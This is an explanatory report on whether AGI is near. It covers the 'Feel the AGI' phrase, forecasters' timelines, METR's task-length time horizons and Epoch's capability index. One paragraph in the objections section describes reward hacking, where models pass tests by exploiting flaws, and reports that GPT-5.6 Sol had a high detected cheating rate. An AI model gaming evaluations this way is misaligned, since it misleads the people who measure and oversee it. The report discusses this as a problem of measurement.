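# The factual questions behind expecting AGI soon: the speed of AI progress, robots in the physical world, and a possible stall near human level

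## What "feeling the AGI" means and which facts it depends on

"Feeling the AGI" is an AI industry phrase for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive within a few years and transform society. AGI is AI that can do every kind of intellectual work that people can, though definitions vary. Whether this expectation is right depends largely on how fast AI abilities are growing, whether they extend to machines that do physical work, and whether growth stalls once AI is about as capable as people.

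### The phrase and its history

The phrase comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that Sutskever had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. Other accounts describe repeated chants. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes him leading them around the office, while Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, quoted in Machine Learning Times, writes that he "is said to have" led them at team meetings. Sutskever seems to have meant the phrase seriously, since Fortune (2025), drawing on a book by Hao, reported that in 2023 he was already planning for the day his team would win the race to AGI.

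The expectation reached a general audience in March 2025. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein said that people from AI laboratories and government kept telling him "It's really about to happen". Columbia Journalism Review (2025) explained that they meant in two to three years. Shortly afterwards, his colleague Kevin Roose published *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* (2025), in which he expected one or more companies to claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. The column's web address, as cited in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, contains the words "why-im-feeling-the-agi".

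People who use the phrase disagree about what it means. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI" there is?*, one contributor reserves it for people who grasp the consequences of AGI. Picturing a better chatbot and some lost call-centre jobs is not enough for this contributor, who has in mind trillions of autonomous agents covering the Earth with robot factories. Another thinks it means remembering, when making a 20-year plan, that transformative AI will probably disrupt it. A third uses it to criticise people who expect AGI soon because those around them do.

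The industry's mood has swung quickly, which gives some support to the critical reading. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* how expected timelines shortened early that year and lengthened again later. They then shortened once more. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade; two months later he said he had never felt so far behind in his own profession. Because such moods have moved somewhat independently of the technology, as Wiblin observes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, a feeling is weak evidence either way.

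### Basic concepts

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They can write an essay or a computer program by repeating this prediction. Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, and training compute is the number of calculations this takes. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

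After the initial training on text, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It works best on verifiable tasks, such as proofs or programs with tests, where a computer can easily check the result. Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's messaging system, to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

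The term AGI is older, and sources differ on who coined it and what it means. The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* traces it to the researcher Mark Gubrud in 1997, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". The newsletter jasmi.news, in *agi (disambiguation)*, credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with coining and popularising it in 2002. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly uses a threshold of $100 billion in profits.

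Definitions of AGI differ so much that whether it is already here or a decade away can depend on which one is used. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, published in January, Sloan (2026) argued that AGI had already arrived because models had become general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same around that time, according to the Atlantic article *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026).

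Two related terms avoid part of this problem. Transformative AI is AI that affects society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people across a broad range of intellectual work, while AGI matches them.

### Three questions and what would settle them

The question about **speed** is whether AI abilities are growing fast enough to cover the full range of intellectual work within a few years, say by the end of 2029. A yes would mean that the pace of 2025 and 2026 continues and that the gains appear in ordinary, untidy work as well as in tests. A no could mean that growth falls back to a slower pace, or that it remains fast but only in coding, mathematics and similar fields.

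The question about **robots** is whether AI can do physical work in general. The answer is yes only if a machine can enter an unfamiliar home or workplace, take an instruction and do most ordinary manual jobs there, at about human speed, without supervision and for less than a person's wage. A robot that performs a few rehearsed tasks very well doesn't meet that standard. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with comparatively long forecasts, expects AI to control robots in simple tasks like folding laundry at roughly human speed during 2027 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). That would be real progress, but well short of general physical work.

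The **plateau** question is whether progress slows down for good at or near human level. The answer would be yes if several generations of models, each trained with much more compute than the last, stayed within the human range, which runs from a weak or average performer to the best person alive. It would be no if AI passed the best people in most intellectual work and kept improving. A few months of little progress would not settle the question. As Wiblin explains, companies train a new largest-ever model from scratch only every year or two, so some of the gains come in jumps.

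AI can also be above human level in some skills and below it in others. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls AI capabilities "spiky", saying that AI is in many ways superintelligent at mathematics but still lacks parts of common sense. The question of a plateau therefore needs a separate answer for each skill, because AI could stall in one and be superhuman in another.

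### What the combinations would mean

If each of the three questions has a yes-or-no answer, there are eight possible futures. The timings below are rough and assume that people are willing to use the technology.

| Growth in ability | General robots | Near human level | How soon society changes | How widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | Continues | Within years | Almost all work, including the building of more chips and robots |
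| Fast | Yes | Stalls | Within years | Most existing jobs; science speeds up through numbers more than brilliance |
| Fast | No | Continues | Within years for research and office work, later elsewhere | Ideas arrive faster than anyone can build or test them |
| Fast | No | Stalls | Within years for office work | Building, farming and care stay mostly human |
| Slow | Yes | Continues | Over decades | Eventually all work; manual jobs may change first |
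| Slow | Yes | Stalls | Over decades | Gradual automation, up to the level of a capable person |
| Slow | No | Continues | Over decades | Intellectual work passes out of human reach, with long warning |
| Slow | No | Stalls | Over decades, if at all | A useful technology among others |

The robot factories in the LessWrong thread belong in the top row because they depend on all three answers going the same way. A person can expect AGI soon without expecting those factories.

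Fast AI progress without robots would still cause great upheaval, but its effects would be uneven. Software would do the planning and people would do the physical work. A small version of this already exists in Stockholm, where the company Andon Labs has put an AI in charge of a café. According to Wiblin, the AI orders the food and manages two human baristas through a messaging app. In such an economy, physical labour would be the scarce resource, so manual workers might well gain while office workers lose.

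A stall at human level would be less of a reprieve than it sounds, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Wiblin reports an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which found that when AI succeeded at tasks from a well-known software set, it cost around 3% of what a human professional would. At that price, one salary buys more than thirty times as much labour on the tasks the AI can do. Human-level AI at that cost would transform office work even without superintelligence. A stall would, however, rule out the more extreme hope and fear that machines will understand things no person can.

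Slow progress that never stalls reaches the same outcome as fast progress but leaves more time to prepare. Even that time may be shorter than it seems. Wiblin regards 2036, a late date in this debate, as very soon for a society that must absorb such a shock.

The answers also affect one another. Designing a robot is intellectual work, so AI that surpassed the best engineers would make a yes to the robot question more likely, although building and testing the robots could still go no faster than the physical world allows. If AI speeds up AI research, a yes to the speed question makes a plateau less likely. None of the rows determines how quickly people adopt AI, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect to depend more on people and organisations than on capability.

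### Who expects what

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" in a demanding sense, to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. In February 2026 he said AGI might take another decade, according to the excerpt of Wong's article in Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*. In October the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029.

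Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, expects an easier target to be met sooner. By "Minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, though it need not match an Einstein. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of this before 2028, then thirteen months away, at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg (November 2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg and Hassabis could both be right, because typical human ability may arrive a year or two before the full range.

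Sutskever, who started the chant, is now the most cautious of the three. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person does and then goes beyond people would take 5 to 20 years, which means roughly 2030 to 2045. He expects it to be "like a super intelligent 15 year old", more a fast learner than a finished expert. He also said that making current models a hundred times larger would make a difference but not transform what they can do, and that the field needs new research. The post *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he doesn't explain how such a learner would work, and quotes his admission that these are systems "we don't know how to build". The objection is fair, but it is a reason to be less confident in any date, whether early or late.

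Two years earlier Sutskever had believed that superintelligence could come within ten years, according to Fortune (2023), so his range had widened towards later dates. He does not appear to have revised it since. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described him as silent, amid rumours that his company, Safe Superintelligence, was close to releasing a model that keeps learning as it reads. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* described a search for a different route to advanced AI, possibly one without today's language models. In a University of Toronto speech in June 2025, before the interview, Sutskever said that AI will one day do everything people can do, but he gave no date. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* makes that statement look more recent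 than it is.

All three men have money and reputation at stake in their views, so it helps to compare their forecasts with those from outside the companies, which differ at least as much. In November 2026, Patel brought together Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that a rapid, self-reinforcing advance produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he takes seriously the possibility of a gap of many years between the most capable software and an economy that runs without people. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away and argues for spreading expectations over a broad range of dates.

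### Where optimists and sceptics part

These people have mostly seen the same evidence. Wiblin, whose own forecast shortened by about a year during the first half of 2026, attributes their remaining disagreement to four things nobody knows.

One of these facts is how broad an AI's skills must be before it can do AI research by itself. It needs more than excellent coding skills. It may need the insight of a star researcher, or average judgement may be enough if a great many copies of it think fast.

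Another question is whether today's models lack some ability that general intelligence requires and that current training cannot easily supply. Wiblin's candidates are learning from few examples, coping with situations far from anything in the training data, and original insight. Sutskever bases his case on such a gap. The sceptics' record here is mixed. In late 2025 many of them named the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, as a barrier to useful agents. Useful agents arrived within months, without any progress on continual learning as far as Wiblin could tell. Original insight has also become a weaker candidate since Wiblin spoke. Turner told NDTV that by October 2026 OpenAI's internal models had solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades, after a few hours' work.

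Mathematics is ideally suited to reinforcement learning, though, which raises perhaps the hardest of the four questions. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much training on verifiable tasks improves performance on everything else. If it helps a lot, more of the same training could bring models to human level at running a business or directing a research programme. Otherwise, models will become superhuman programmers but remain mediocre managers. Wiblin points out that no existing test can show whether the gap between models' performance on clean and messy tasks is narrowing. Models are improving at both, and there is no common unit for comparing the two rates.

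The last is computing power. A company that replaced its entire research staff with AI would still need chips to run experiments and train models. Wiblin thinks research might then go only twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast, and currently sees no good way to tell which.

Wiblin's list does not include robots. The dispute he describes, between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who think it is 15 to 25 years away, is almost wholly about speed and the plateau. He adds that by 2030 the AI industry is on course to use a very large share of all the chips and memory the world makes, and after that it can no longer grow by taking them from phones and games consoles. If AGI has not come by then, he expects progress to slow.

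## Measuring speed by the length of tasks AI can complete

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which models from 2019 and 2026 both get meaningful scores. Most benchmarks don't provide one, because early models score near zero and later ones soon reach the maximum. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead uses the time people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The resulting chart is now among the most widely shared in the debate over AGI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters consider METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

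### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks. Its 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and the hardest projects took eight hours or more. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Failed attempts don't count, although nearly half the attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

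Next, each model works as an agent and attempts every task about eight times. Software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, an attempt succeeds when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, describes this fall against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight. The formula simplifies to:

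p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. Fitting the formula separately to each model's results gives that model's values of h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose that an invented model attempts five tasks eight times each:

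| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 7 | 87% |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 75% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 50% |
| 3 hours | 2 | 25% |
| 7 hours | 1 | 12.5% |

In the best fit, β is about 1 and h is 60 minutes, so the 50% time horizon is one hour. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 15 minutes. A more erratic model, which fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, could have the same 50% horizon with a β of 0.5, but its 80% horizon would be under four minutes.

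Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, again on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, although people often take it to mean how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

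### The measurements from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from then until early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including about twice as many as before that take people eight hours or more. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and since 2024 it was 89. Some of that difference comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the trend steeper without any new model. METR considers the new set an improvement but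 acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

These are METR's estimates on the new tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
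| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5–55 hours |

The first four rows date from January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by making the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure the more useful one for deciding how much work to hand to an agent without review. Some uses require more than 80% reliability, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon. It estimates that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors.

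METR's page logged no updates to the series between 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview, and 6 October, when Metavert read the data. On 20 November METR published results on a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report in The Information, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

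That is close to what the earlier trend predicted. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 131 days reaches 40 hours around the end of September, whereas one that doubles every seven months would reach 40 hours only in early 2027. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The result is still better than METR expected when it began. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) forecast that agents would manage a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years if the trend held.

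The November update also included tasks that software can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for them.

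### Why the older figures are unreliable above 16 hours

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks remained that could show where its limit was. METR therefore warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and most of the interval for Mythos Preview is above 16 hours. When people drew conclusions from the Opus 4.6 result, METR's David Rein replied that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as Understanding AI reported.

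Near the upper limit of what the test can measure, small choices in method can change the estimated horizon a lot. METR (2026) examined several of these choices in March. Counting only METR's private tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

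Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve can fall more steeply, and it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons.

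Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing three people on one month-long task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human time in the original paper. METR's November tasks are much longer, and their human times are mostly estimates.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

METR's preferred milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 14 times the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times. It would reach a working month in June 2027 if it doubled every 131 days, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports would bring the date forward to around March 2027. Kwa and colleagues had predicted a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, before the models of 2025 and 2026 exceeded the long-run trend.

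Errors in the starting point move the milestone less than the choice of doubling time or success rate does. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was five hours, the bottom of its interval, the milestone comes five and a half months later at the faster pace. Using the slower doubling time delays it by ten months. Raising the required success rate to 80% delays it further. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, a model needs 7.2 doublings to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, which would happen in late summer 2028 at the faster pace or in spring 2030 at the slower one. This assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate, as they have so far.

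The calculation also assumes that a month-long task is simply a longer version of an eight-hour one. In January, METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. None of its tasks required going back and forth with a person, so it could not say how much supervision an AI with a very long horizon would need. If the June 2027 date proves right, AI will be able to complete about half of a set of well-specified, month-long software projects. That would be an enormous change for programmers, but such projects don't cover the full range of intellectual work.

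### The main objections

**Estimated task lengths.** METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and noise of this size probably exaggerates the longest horizons. One attempt to correct for it lowered them by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. METR argues that these errors barely affect the doubling time because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. If every task length were overstated by a factor of two, the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working month would slip by only one doubling time.

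That defence works for errors that are the same at every task length. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if researchers systematically misjudge only the long tasks, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. The objection is stronger now that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who are new to the project, as a new hire or freelancer would be. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. If the same ratio held everywhere, a task that METR lists as 12 hours would take an insider between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. METR acknowledges that its numbers describe work by someone with little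 or no prior context.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam extends this argument with data from inside AI companies. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time at real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam estimated those horizons by converting a general index of AI ability (the ECI) into task lengths, not by measuring them directly. Unfamiliarity with the project could also account for perhaps a factor of ten, which would still leave a gap of three or four times.

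His claim that the gap is widening is more serious, because a constant gap would delay the forecast without slowing the trend. But he bases it on only a few months of data from one company, from June to October 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents did improve at real work, with their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in October.

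Models sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for this and rescores the attempts it catches. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup, and that its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. As models get better at finding loopholes, the measurement depends more on how well METR can find them before the models do.

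Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve that later levels off. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that an S-curve looks like an exponential before it bends, so tiny differences in the data would lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve yet, but it isn't evidence against one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth since 2024 to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and expects the slowdown once this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The 3.6-month figure from November suggests that no such slowdown had appeared by then.

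The trend could also speed up. An AI that could do everything people do would have no upper limit on its horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point before AGI. METR warns that there is little data on when or how sharply this would happen. Depending on the assumptions made about it, the AI Futures Project's model puts the arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

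Doubling the length of tasks AI can complete may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in the following year the time horizon rose from about one hour to 12, well beyond the range where progress is easier, doubling roughly every 100 days.

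### Other kinds of work

All these numbers are for software and closely related research. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software. Horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. If horizons in both software and computer use double every 131 days, computer use lags software by roughly two to two and a half years.

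But length doesn't predict difficulty everywhere. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between their success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes. METR says it still doesn't know why. Even among METR's own tasks, models do worse on "messy" ones, such as those where the situation changes while the model works, than on tidy ones of the same length. Kwa and colleagues found that performance on both kinds had improved at a similar rate up to early 2025. Separately, METR found that scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

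AI lags much further behind in physical work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best models could complete software tasks that take hours.

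## Whether progress has accelerated

METR's time horizons cover little besides software. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 50 benchmarks into one score per model. By this measure, the pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and two models released in November 2026 scored well above the faster trend.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

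Averaging benchmark scores wouldn't work, because no model has taken every benchmark, and 60% on a hard test can reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a statistical method that is also common in modern IQ tests. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the equation:

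score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve METR also uses. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the steepness sets how quickly scores climb as ability increases. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and steepness together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose that two invented benchmarks both have a steepness of 1 and that the easy one has a difficulty of 0:

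| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | not tested | 2 |
| Y | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Z | not tested | 73% | 3 |

Model Y took both tests, so its results put them on the same scale. Its 73% puts it one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and its 27% puts it one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 2. Model Z is one unit above that, so it ranks ahead of model X. In practice, Epoch has about 200 models, most of which have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, and it must also estimate each benchmark's steepness, so the scores have wide margins of error. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has a score of 162.5 and a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8.

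Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The zero is arbitrary, as in Celsius, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A high score doesn't mean that a model can do a job, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees. The overall score also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

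### The break in 2024

Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that the best models had improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration from October 2024. Epoch's 8-point estimate is based partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch considers very uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch left those scores out, divided the models by type, and found that reasoning models had gained 14 points a year and other models 6.

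Two lines will almost always fit past data better than one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break by comparing how well different curves predicted later data. Epoch compared eight curves, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and others, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early models and predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

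It ran this test on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish how large it is.

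WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. In this benchmark a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, conditions that companies have not targeted in their recent reinforcement learning. Only about a year of results predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. But the result fits Epoch's warning that the measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of verifiable tasks in mathematics and programming. Evidence of a general acceleration would have to come from other kinds of work, and few benchmarks outside these fields cover enough generations of models to provide it.

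Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration. In Epoch's September data, the top score barely rose between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). The best non-reasoning models then gained 10 points in under 11 months, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.6) to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (137.6). That rate, about 11 points a year, is closer to the pace of reasoning models than to the 6 points a year that Epoch fits to the whole period. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, so scores may not really have been flat in the first year. If they were, non-reasoning models had already started improving faster before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

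### The jump in November 2026

According to the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Set against Epoch's September trend line for reasoning models, recent records look like this:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
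| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

Epoch used the three earlier models to draw the line, so Fable 5.2 is the only test of it. The 90% range for a new record in early November runs from about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the upper edge. The line rises 14 points a year and would not reach 174 until mid-April 2027, so this level of ability arrived about five months early. The record rose by about 27 points a year between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

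Part of the gap may come from the index itself, because old scores can change when Epoch refits it with new results. Claude Opus 5 scored 159 in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and 161.6 in September. GPT-6 Astra went from the 166 that Lee reported to 169 in November. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar three-point shift, it would be about 171 on the September scale, well within the expected range. But refitting doesn't explain the whole gap, because Fable 5.2 is also five points above GPT-6 Astra's November score, and an increase of that size normally takes more than four months.

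The June starting point may also be too low. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked test questions and that, on one index, about 8% of Fable 5's tasks went to a weaker model.

Anthropic may have achieved some of the improvement by having the model use more computing power on each task. Fable 5.2 also leads a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026). In July the leader was Opus 5, which scored 61 on that month's version of the index at $2.03 per task. With Fable 5.2 set one level below maximum effort, the top models tie at 62, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The ability is real at either setting, but a company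 can't keep increasing its spending per task tenfold.

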